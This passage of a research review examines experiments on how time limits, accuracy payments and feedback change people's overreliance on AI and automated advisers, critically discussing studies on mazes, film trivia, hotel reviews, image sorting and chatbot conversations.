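Most of this apparent increase in deference probably comes from worse first answers. People who see two faces for 2 seconds make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate system more often and have more chances to switch to its answer. The reported averages suggest that people switched in a little under half of their disagreements with the system at either viewing time, so the shorter time doesn't seem to have made them much more likely to switch in any one disagreement. They were more likely to switch when unsure, though. When the system was right, they switched to its verdict on 30% of trials where they had called their first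 answer a guess, and on 6.7% where they had felt definite.

Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors, but they found no reliable increase. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. This pattern is in the direction they had predicted, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so this part of the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also found no significant effects of time pressure on reliance.

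The order of advice also mattered in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), in which people screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter time harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time harmed performance only for people without the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the effects of time pressure, but only if people make their own assessment first.

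That conflicts with the alien puzzles, where advice given first also kept hurried people's accuracy from falling much. The tasks may explain the difference. A hurried person can copy a recommended medicine without working through the rules, but someone who sees an aid's assessment of a bag may still want to look for the knife. Rieger and Manzey also measured overall performance, which doesn't by itself show how much wrong advice people accepted. In both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

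### When hurrying people helps

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid. People depended on the aid more when under time pressure. This greater dependence improved the combined performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

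*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes related work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People who were rushed followed the aid and matched or beat its performance. Here the slower people relied on the aid too little, and time pressure partly corrected that. Tunstall and Rice found less benefit when the targets were easy to find, which makes sense because people who can see a target for themselves have less to gain from an aid.

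Time pressure made people here more likely to accept advice, but no better at telling a good aid from a bad one. Whether accepting more advice was an improvement depended on how reliable the aid was. An organisation that hurried its staff to make them use a good system would also make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

People can also use an aid more often without accepting its output uncritically. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) tightened the time requirements towards the end of a simulated mission. People called on the automation more often, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly. They may have been using it to carry out the plan they would have followed anyway.

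### When deference rises, falls or stays the same

A time limit is most likely to increase overreliance when people see the advice at the start and the limit covers the whole decision. They then already have an answer and can save time by not checking it. The effect should be larger when checking takes several steps, as with the alien puzzles, and when people have no strong view of their own.

If people answer before seeing the advice and the limit shortens only their time to study the case, they tend to change their answers more often, partly because their first answers are worse. With a good adviser, most of those changes will be corrections. Cao and colleagues found mixed results across their two tasks, so the outcome may not be the same everywhere.

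People tend to defer less when they have committed to an answer and then have too little time to consider the advice. This is the only one of these cases in which a deadline has fairly regularly reduced reliance. It would be a poor safety measure because it doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong.

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit covered both consulting the chatbot and answering, so it could have discouraged checking and made the chatbot harder to use. These effects may have cancelled out, which would explain why people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit as without it, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. Haduong and Smith combined pressure with different kinds of explanation and found that some combinations improved people's use of advice and others worsened it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave AI advice slightly more weight under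 time pressure (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without it).

The effect of a time limit also depends on how long the task takes. Thirty seconds may be plenty for judging two faces but far too little for reading a medical record. A limit that most people would have met anyway should have no effect, and one too short for reading the advice could make people guess. Experiments rarely test several limits on the same task, so it is hard to say at what length the effect changes.

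### Deadlines and enforced delays

A deadline sets the maximum time a person can take, while an enforced delay sets the minimum. Even if hurrying people makes them overrely, the evidence that making them wait has the opposite effect is weaker than it first appears.

Rastogi and colleagues tried giving people more time with an AI adviser. They recruited 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly study time. The workers practised on 15 cases, seeing the right answer after each, and learned that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right on only 58.3% of the 36 test cases.

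In eight of these test cases, Rastogi and colleagues reversed the AI's prediction before showing it to the workers. They chose cases of medium difficulty that the AI had got right. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, in random order. They disagreed with the false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them reject errors they could recognise, without making them more suspicious of the AI in general.

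Each additional second increased disagreement by an estimated one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points. The sample was small, and each person saw only two traps at each time limit.

Nobody in the experiment could move on until the allotted time had run out, so people given 25 seconds had both a looser deadline and a longer compulsory wait than people given 10. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all their time. The improvement could have come from the looser deadline, the longer wait, or both. A group that could answer whenever it liked would have helped to separate these explanations.

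Experiments without an adviser suggest that removing pressure to answer quickly improves accuracy more than making people slow down. In one, 1,471 people answered classic problems in statistical reasoning online. Those told to give their first intuitive answer got 52.2% right, compared with 58.9% for those given no instructions about speed. People told to reflect carefully got 61.6% right, but their gain over the group with no instructions was not statistically reliable in most of the analyses. In another experiment, with 3,667 people, limits of 5 or 10 seconds lowered scores on reasoning puzzles, but a compulsory wait of 10 or 20 seconds did not raise them.

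One reason is that people who are free to choose often take about as much time as they can use. Another is that extra time doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Someone who doesn't know the relevant rule of probability can think for another minute and only become surer of the wrong answer. The same should apply to checking advice. A delay can help someone who could find the error but wouldn't otherwise have looked for it.

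In *Raising the Stakes*, a 2025 experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, people who took longer to decide more often kept right answers against wrong advice, but less often accepted right advice. An imposed delay might not have the same effects, because people chose their own pace and may have spent longer on cases where they already doubted the AI. The link between longer decision times and keeping right answers also seems to have disappeared in the group with higher stakes.

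If extra time reduces acceptance of good advice as well as bad, it makes sense to give people that time when the adviser is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in a follow-up experiment, giving people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time. But when people could also see how confident the AI was, they became better at rejecting its wrong low-confidence predictions. This approach depends on the adviser's confidence being a good guide to its errors, because people have the least time to catch the errors it makes with high confidence.

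## How far does paying for accuracy reduce deference?

Extra time helps only people who use it to check the advice, and payment gives people a reason to check. When people can work out the answer for themselves, higher pay for accuracy usually makes them accept less wrong advice, though they still accept a good deal of it. When they can't tell whether the advice is right, payment does little and may even do harm. The effect also depends on what is rewarded, because a bonus for right answers pays people the same whether they copy the answer or work it out.

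Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, but other researchers have varied the payment alone.

### Mazes at one cent and at fifty cents

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out to show that overreliance is a choice. Other researchers had attributed it to anchoring, misplaced trust or a general dislike of effort, which would make it more or less inevitable. But people don't always defer to everyday software. They rarely send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email, for example. If people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, they should accept wrong advice less often when checking gets easier or pays more.

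In the test, people worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some people also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The task takes patience but no special knowledge. With four exits, someone guessing at random would match a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time.

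In the payment experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50. Each person earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They had practised with feedback but received none during these mazes, so the difference between the two halves can't come from learning how good the AI was.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the 50-cent rate than at the 1-cent rate. The estimated effect was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), on what appears to be a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Someone who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 37% at 50 cents, with a 95% interval from 26% to 50%.

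This is good evidence that payment matters, but it took a fifty-fold rise in pay to produce the effect. In the same experiment, showing the highlighted path made mistakes easy to see and had a much larger effect than the higher pay. Its effect was 2.47 on the same scale, enough to take that person from 60% to about 11%.

The effect of payment might also be smaller outside this design. The same people worked at both rates, so 1 cent must have seemed small next to 50 cents, and some may have saved their effort for the mazes that paid more. Each person also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate.

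In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated how much money people thought saving effort was worth. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggested exit and a smaller sum for solving one that also came with an explanation. The researchers changed the smaller sum after each choice to find how much pay people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written list of turns ("left, up, right" and so on). Since 100 credits were worth 10 cents, the easier format was worth about 2 cents per maze. Because people valued the saved effort at so little, it is not surprising that a bonus of a few cents can change what online workers do.

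### Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

Payment had less effect in the July 2026 experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. They picked details largely missing from online text so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, made up a wrong answer almost every time, although several leading models of the time often got most of the questions right.

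Three of the five experiments, with 2,508 people, tested payment. In the paid groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, people with access to the AI chose whether to ask for its advice on each question. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI | Requests for advice, out of six |
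|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% | 5.44 → 4.93 |
| Study 3 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% | 5.27 → 4.53 |
| Study 4 | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% | not applicable |

*Each cell gives the figure without payment, then with it.*

In Study 3, people with access to the AI asked for its advice less often when they were paid for accuracy, but they still asked on about three questions in four. They also got more questions right, though still well below the 27% or 28% that people got right without the AI. Payment recovered about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having access to the AI. The same was true in Study 4, where people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so the improvement there must have come from what they did with it.

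One sentence in the results for Study 4 wrongly places the gain in accuracy where AI advice was "unavailable". The paper's figures show that accuracy doubled with the AI and didn't change without it.

Payment also affected whether people gave right answers or said "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly. If the percentages are shares of all six questions, wrong answers in Study 3 fell from about 87% to 76% among people with the AI. Roughly half of those wrong answers were replaced by right answers and half by "I don't know". Among people without the AI, wrong answers fell from about 40% to 32%, and "I don't know" replaced all of them. So payment mostly made people without the AI more cautious, but it also led some people with the AI to give right answers they would otherwise have abandoned for its advice.

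People with the AI would still have done better to decline every question, which would have cost them nothing. They answered 16% right and 76% wrong, which under the payment rule comes to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI lost about 3 cents.

The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest why so many people answered anyway. Since a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, it made sense to answer only with a better than even chance of being right. Paid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average but were right 17% of the time. If they thought they had a 73.5% chance, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents per question by answering. A larger bonus would have made answering look even better to them, but would not have given them the reason they needed to doubt the advice.

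Overconfidence in the AI can't be the whole explanation, though. Paid people who didn't have the AI had an average confidence of 37.7, yet they declined only 21% of the questions. Many people seem to dislike leaving an answer blank, even when they think a guess will probably cost them money.

Reminding people of the payment rule may also matter. In Study 2, people read the rule once before they began, and payment had no detectable effect on how often those with the AI said "I don't know". In Study 3, the rule appeared with every question, and the rate rose from 2% to 8%. But Marcoccia and colleagues also stopped asking for confidence ratings, because they suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so either change could be responsible.

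These experiments can't show whether payment helped people tell right advice from wrong, because almost all the advice was wrong. They also did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. In Studies 3 and 4, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI, which suggests that it led few of them to search the web.

### A fine for errors, and a bonus against the clock

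Haduong and Smith found no such benefit when they raised the stakes for people judging hotel reviews. All 302 participants worked under three payment rules, with eight reviews under each:

- 50 cents for a right answer;
- 50 cents for a right answer and a fine of 80 cents for a wrong one;
- 50 cents for a right answer given within 30 seconds.

Every rule included the 50-cent bonus, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a fine or time pressure to a payment, not the effect of payment itself. Haduong and Smith expected the fine to improve people's use of advice and time pressure to worsen it.

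People facing the fine spent 40% longer on their first answer than those under the plain bonus and 10% longer considering the advice, but final accuracy was 55% under both rules. They also became slightly worse at resisting wrong advice. Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people kept when the adviser disagreed, fell by 6% among those who saw only the adviser's verdict and by 8% among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Only the second drop was statistically reliable. In a third group, which saw the review with the words that influenced the verdict highlighted, the fine left self-reliance unchanged and made people somewhat more willing to accept right advice.

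Under the timed bonus, final accuracy was 52%. The harm was clearest when people saw ChatGPT's explanations. They corrected fewer of their wrong answers after right advice and gave up more of their right answers after wrong advice. If they had simply deferred more, they would have made more corrections, so haste seems to have made them worse at choosing when to follow the advice. One participant, however, did describe simply deferring: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." People took only about 20 seconds per review, leaving a third of the allowed time unused, so seeing a running clock may have made them hurry more than the limit required.

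The paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Its results table gives identical values for all three explanation groups, but its text reports that people with ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate, so at least one must be wrong. The main statistical model combines the fine and the clock into one measure of pressure. Greater pressure was linked to lower self-reliance, meaning more overreliance, but not clearly to how often people accepted right advice when they had been wrong. The separate comparisons are more useful for judging the fine, but they are noisy because each person had only about two reviews under each rule where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

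The first version of the paper reported that pressure improved people's use of advice. The later results don't support that, so it would be a mistake to keep citing the study as evidence that higher stakes make people more careful with AI.

The simplest explanation for the fine's failure is that extra effort barely improved people's judgments. Before seeing the advice, they judged about 52% of reviews correctly under the plain bonus and 54% under the fine, so 40% more reading time brought at most two more correct answers per hundred. The adviser was right half the time, so checking was hardly more accurate than copying, and by the earlier inequality a larger sum gave people little more reason to check. Extra effort is more useful in a maze, where anyone who keeps going will find the way out.

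That explains why the fine didn't help, but not why it might have done harm. People who fear losing money on a question they can't answer may want something to rely on, and only the adviser was available. Unlike people in the film experiments, they also couldn't decline to answer. With a fine of 80 cents and a bonus of 50, a person had to be right more than 61.5% of the time to come out ahead, and few people can do that with hotel reviews. However, Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour and topped up those who fell short, which may have made people worry less about the fine.

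### Paying for right answers also pays for copying

The usual bonus has a flaw that a larger sum reduces but doesn't remove. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a person who knows exactly how accurate both they and the adviser are. A right answer earns the same whether they copy it or work it out. With effort cost c and pay at stake b, the earlier inequality then means that they do best to copy whenever the adviser's accuracy, q, is high enough compared with their own, v:

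q ≥ v − c/b

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one pays nothing, and people would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should copy any adviser that is right at least 63% of the time. If the payment is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 78%, and it reaches 80% only if working out the answer takes no effort.

Holstein and colleagues propose an extra payment, s, for people who choose to solve the problem themselves and get it right. The condition for copying becomes

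q ≥ v + (sv − c)/b

If sv equals c, the last term is zero, and the person copies the adviser only if it is at least as accurate as they are. In the example, this happens when s is 1.25 pence. A larger s gives people a reason to work alone even when the adviser is more accurate.

Holstein and colleagues call the original rule a misalignment of incentives, which is fair if an organisation wants as many right answers as possible. For the worker, though, copying the advice in these cases is a sensible way to avoid work that pays too little for the effort.

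They tested the idea on 180 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the adviser's label and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the label or classify the picture themselves on a new screen that didn't show the label. They had five minutes for 30 pictures, so spending longer on one left less time for the others.

One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for any picture they chose to solve and got right. The third also earned 3 pence, but could get a 6-pence bonus only on pictures where the adviser had low confidence. The maximum payment was £1.80 under every scheme.

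| | Ordinary payment | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then entered the adviser's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the adviser | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

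Both bonuses greatly reduced what Holstein and colleagues call reliance, but their measure counts all advice that people accepted without trying to solve the picture, whether it was right or wrong. Their closest measure of overreliance is how often people accepted advice on pictures where people usually do better than the adviser. This was only 22% under the ordinary payment, and the bonuses lowered it to 15% and 13%. Most of the deference that the bonuses removed had been good for accuracy, because acceptance fell much more on pictures where the adviser was better than people, from 73% to 30% with the fixed bonus and to 52% with the targeted one.

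If people had really stopped using the advice, their accuracy should have fallen on the pictures where the adviser was better. Instead, it rose under both schemes, from 81% to 84% and 87%. Many people probably pressed the button to solve the picture themselves and then entered the answer they had just seen. One participant admitted to solving pictures alone "in order to receive the bonus" even when the recommendation was correct. Some of the matching answers must be honest agreement, since two careful judges will give a clear picture the same label. But people saw the advice before they chose, so pressing the button could earn them the bonus without showing that they had thought for themselves.

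The targeted bonus did better because it directed people to the pictures where the adviser was unsure. In that group, people accepted 10% of suggestions without trying when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't. Holstein and colleagues conclude that targeted incentives improve the joint performance of person and machine, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They report a t-value of about 5 for the one-point gain in overall accuracy, which would normally rule out chance. But the gain is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, a difference that small should give a t-value of about 0.5. The analysis seems to have counted far more independent observations than there were people. If this is corrected, even the seven-point gain on pictures where people usually beat the adviser could be due to chance, though the fall in reliance would still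 be clearly significant.

People paid under the targeted scheme also worked more slowly and reported more mental effort. Assuming accuracy means the share of completed pictures that people got right, they gave about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under the ordinary payment and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer with a long queue of cases might reasonably prefer the ordinary payment. One who worries about particular serious errors might accept the slower pace if the adviser's confidence is a good guide to where those errors are.

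The right bonus would be hard to set in practice because it depends on how much effort each case takes and how likely each worker is to get it right, and an employer can't observe either directly. The same bonus could be too small to motivate a tired beginner but large enough to lead an expert to ignore good advice.

### Would larger sums finish the job?

Most of these payments were pennies, but research on ordinary reasoning errors gives little reason to think that much larger ones would stop people from overrelying on advice. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly cause mistakes, including the Cognitive Reflection Test and a test of anchoring. Some students worked for no bonus, some for ordinary laboratory sums and some for very large ones. The largest payments made students take about 40% longer, but improved their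 answers only slightly or not at all.

Those students had no adviser, so the result doesn't carry over directly. An adviser's mistake may be easier to correct than one's own, because someone who already knows the answer only has to look at the advice. But Haduong and Smith saw a similar pattern with their fine, where people also spent 40% longer on their first answers and gained almost nothing. Financial incentives reliably increase time and attention, but not the ability to find the error.

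Larger penalties could even increase the demand for advice, because someone who thinks the adviser is more accurate than they are has more reason to use it when mistakes are expensive. In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered a trial called *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in pictures, with 25 cents for each right answer and a penalty of 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one. They expect people facing higher penalties to offer more money for access to the AI.

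The AI in the trial is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who copied it every time would earn 12.5 cents per task on average under the lowest penalty and about 4 cents under the highest, so copying always pays more than doing nothing. Whether it pays more than counting depends on how well the person counts. The trial records separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they then adopt it. It also pays them to report honestly how accurate they think the AI is. None of the payment experiments above did this, and it should help to show whether people who keep copying under a penalty are avoiding effort or think the AI is accurate.

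The trial will provide less evidence about time limits than its title suggests, because everyone has the same amount of time for each task. It also tests a narrow range of stakes. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer rises by two-thirds, from 37.5 to 62.5 cents, compared with a fifty-fold increase in the maze experiment. Data collection was due to end on 7 October 2026, and the registry entry, last updated in September, gives no results.

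## What do people learn about an adviser from feedback?

Feedback can show people whether an adviser deserves their trust, while payment only gives them a reason to check its advice. In experiments where payment can't explain the difference, people follow an adviser less after learning that it has been wrong and more after learning that it has been right. They seem to learn how often an adviser errs more easily than which of its answers to doubt. Feedback therefore helps most against a bad adviser, and it can make people more likely to accept a good adviser's occasional mistakes.

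### Four kinds of feedback

With outcome feedback, people learn after a decision whether their own answer was correct. They may also learn whether the adviser's answer was correct, which they can't always work out from their own result. For example, someone who overrides the adviser on a question with four options, and hears only that they were wrong, doesn't know whether the adviser was right. Summary feedback gives the adviser's accuracy over many cases, such as 80%. In failure training, an instructor deliberately shows people the adviser's errors before they use it for real.

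Suppose an adviser reads 60 typed forms and 40 handwritten ones. It reads all the typed forms correctly but only half the handwritten ones, so it is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that a person working without the adviser would read 70% of either kind correctly. If they know only the adviser's overall accuracy, they should accept all its readings, and they will get 80 forms right. If they have noticed that it makes mistakes only on handwritten forms, they can accept its readings of the typed forms and read the handwritten ones themselves, which gets 60 + 28 = 88 forms right.

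| Feedback | Can it teach how often the adviser errs? | Can it teach on which cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person's own answer was right | Yes, if the person followed the advice; otherwise only sometimes | Yes, after enough errors |
| Whether the adviser's answer was right | Yes | Yes, after enough errors |
| A summary of the adviser's accuracy | Yes, at once | Only if it gives separate figures for different kinds of case |
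| Failures met in training | Not if the instructor stages more failures than usual | Yes, for the kinds of failure shown |

Researchers have rarely compared different kinds of feedback directly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests testing feedback on the right answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both. Participants in that study received AI recommendations without feedback, and as a group they showed no sign of learning over time.

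### Five conversations with a chatbot

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Nobody earned money for accuracy, so payment can't explain the results.

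The third experiment is the clearest test because Jones and colleagues decided at random who got feedback. Of its 420 students, 203 had conversations and the rest saw only a one-line hint. In the first four rounds, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question, so every switch to its answer was overreliance.

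| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

*Share of people who adopted the assistant's wrong answer in the fifth conversation.*

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to whether people followed it. With feedback, people were far less likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong, and far more likely to follow one that had always been right. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, since each group had about 50 people.

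With feedback, people accepted the wrong answer 67% of the time from the adviser with a good record and 21% of the time from the one with a bad record. Jones and colleagues stress this gap, which shows that people used the feedback. But the average over the two records was 44%, about the same as the 43% without feedback. Feedback shifted overreliance from the bad adviser to the good one and barely changed the total. Outside the experiment this shift would usually help, because an adviser with a good record will probably be right next time too.

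Feedback didn't seem to help people judge individual answers. In the first experiment, all 123 students received feedback. On the fifth question, which was one they had been unsure about, the assistant always disagreed with them and was right about half the time. They switched to its answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance.

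After four straight errors, 61% of the students in that experiment still switched, compared with 89% in a separate experiment without feedback. About half the advice was right, so these figures are not overreliance rates. Jones and colleagues also estimated that 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their first answers.

People generally trusted the assistant from the start, so a good record could raise their trust only a little, while errors could lower it a lot. In the fourth experiment, which used online participants and a newer model, people adopted the assistant's answer in 83% of the first conversations where they disagreed with it. By the fifth conversation, the rate was 90% if feedback had shown the assistant to be right every time and 55% if feedback had shown it to be right half the time.

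People sometimes noticed that an assistant gave poor advice and followed it anyway. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, they reported more false statements from the assistant that was always wrong than from the one that was always right, yet they followed both equally often in the last conversation. They may have been confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Or they may have had so little idea of the last answer that following even a doubtful adviser seemed better than guessing.

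### Judging an adviser without feedback

People who get no feedback have to judge an adviser by other signs, such as whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Workers gave their own answer before seeing a model's prediction as advice. All were offered the same $1 bonus for accuracy.

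The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to feel sure about. Lu and Yin made three versions of the model that were each right on 70% of these cases, but one agreed with the majority of people on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on all of them. The three versions then gave identical advice on ten cases that people found harder. Workers followed this advice more often if the model had agreed with them more often on the first 20, even when the advice was wrong.

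An adviser's agreement with people is a reasonable guide to its accuracy if they are usually right when they feel sure. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On questions like those, people would tend to trust an adviser that shares their misconceptions and doubt one that could correct them.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Workers who were given the higher figure then relied more on the model, and their earlier agreement with it no longer reliably affected their reliance. Nobody learned the result of any single case, so this effect came from the summary alone. The advice on the ten harder cases was again identical for everyone, and workers given the higher figure tended to follow both right and wrong recommendations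 more often. The summary changed how readily they accepted advice in general, but there is no sign that it helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

A summary can also go out of date. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) points out that a model's accuracy on one set of data is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on different kinds of cases. Someone who has learned only that a model is right 80% of the time has no way to notice when that accuracy changes.

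### Meeting failures in training

People who see an adviser's errors for themselves can become too suspicious of it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason made them rely on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted. They seem to have taken the explanation as reassurance instead of using it to work out which answers to doubt.

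Failure training is meant to teach something more specific. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

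The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid did fail in training, missing two of ten faults. The researchers gave these students feedback on the faults they had detected, so that they would notice what the aid had missed.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to react in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the second group had from training.

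For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The two groups hardly differed. Training had taught the students that the aid might miss a fault, but they didn't conclude that it might also misdiagnose one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper used false diagnoses in training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't do any extra checking while the aid was silent.

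So people seem to learn about the kind of failure they have experienced. For a system with several functions, Bahner and colleagues recommend training in which each function fails. However, the groups were small and each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on wrong repairs.

More checking would not have prevented every wrong repair, because about a fifth of the students who ordered one had already looked at all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits the wrong repairs in this experiment, but it is too pessimistic about the missed alarms, where experiencing two failures in training made a large difference.

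### Everyday pictures and an emergency robot

In one experiment with feedback after every case, overreliance was almost absent. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), asked 132 online workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. For 192 of the photographs, the workers could see an AI's answer from the start, with shading to show its confidence. After each one, they saw the right answer while the AI's answer was still on the screen, so they learned whether they and the AI had been right.

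Each worker had an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Workers did better with any of the three AIs than alone. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical ceiling, which counts a picture as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. They must therefore have rejected most of the wrong advice on pictures they could recognise themselves.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that the workers showed no automation bias. Their direct test is weak, because it only compares the workers with someone who copies every answer. The workers' accuracy, which was near the ceiling, is better evidence. It doesn't show whether people accepted wrong advice on pictures they would have got wrong anyway, but such advice didn't lower their scores.

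Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they can see one clearly. The workers also had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think again. Finally, the feedback may have taught them when to trust the AI. Every worker had all three advantages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each.

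The confidence ratings are the least convincing explanation. Jones and colleagues' participants and Haduong and Smith's reviewers also rated their confidence, and both groups accepted plenty of wrong advice. Feedback is more plausible, because 192 pictures provide far more practice than four conversations. If feedback was responsible, the workers should have used the advice better at the end of the session than at the start, but the published results are averaged over the whole session.

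Expertise probably explains the most. Someone who can see a dog doesn't need to know an AI's track record to reject the answer "oven". Holstein and colleagues' participants, who sorted similar pictures, also seldom accepted advice without trying to sort the picture themselves when it was a kind that people usually sort better than the adviser. Feedback would matter more for pictures that were hard to make out, where people had to decide how much weight to give the AI's stated confidence.

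In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a robot guided 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), it took some people to the wrong room first and circled there twice. When artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off a few minutes later, all 26 people followed the robot, including those it had guided badly.

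Only 13 of these people had seen the robot guide badly, so the result doesn't prove that nearly everyone would follow it. If one person in five would refuse, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. People may also have followed it for reasons that had little to do with trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers suggested participants knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

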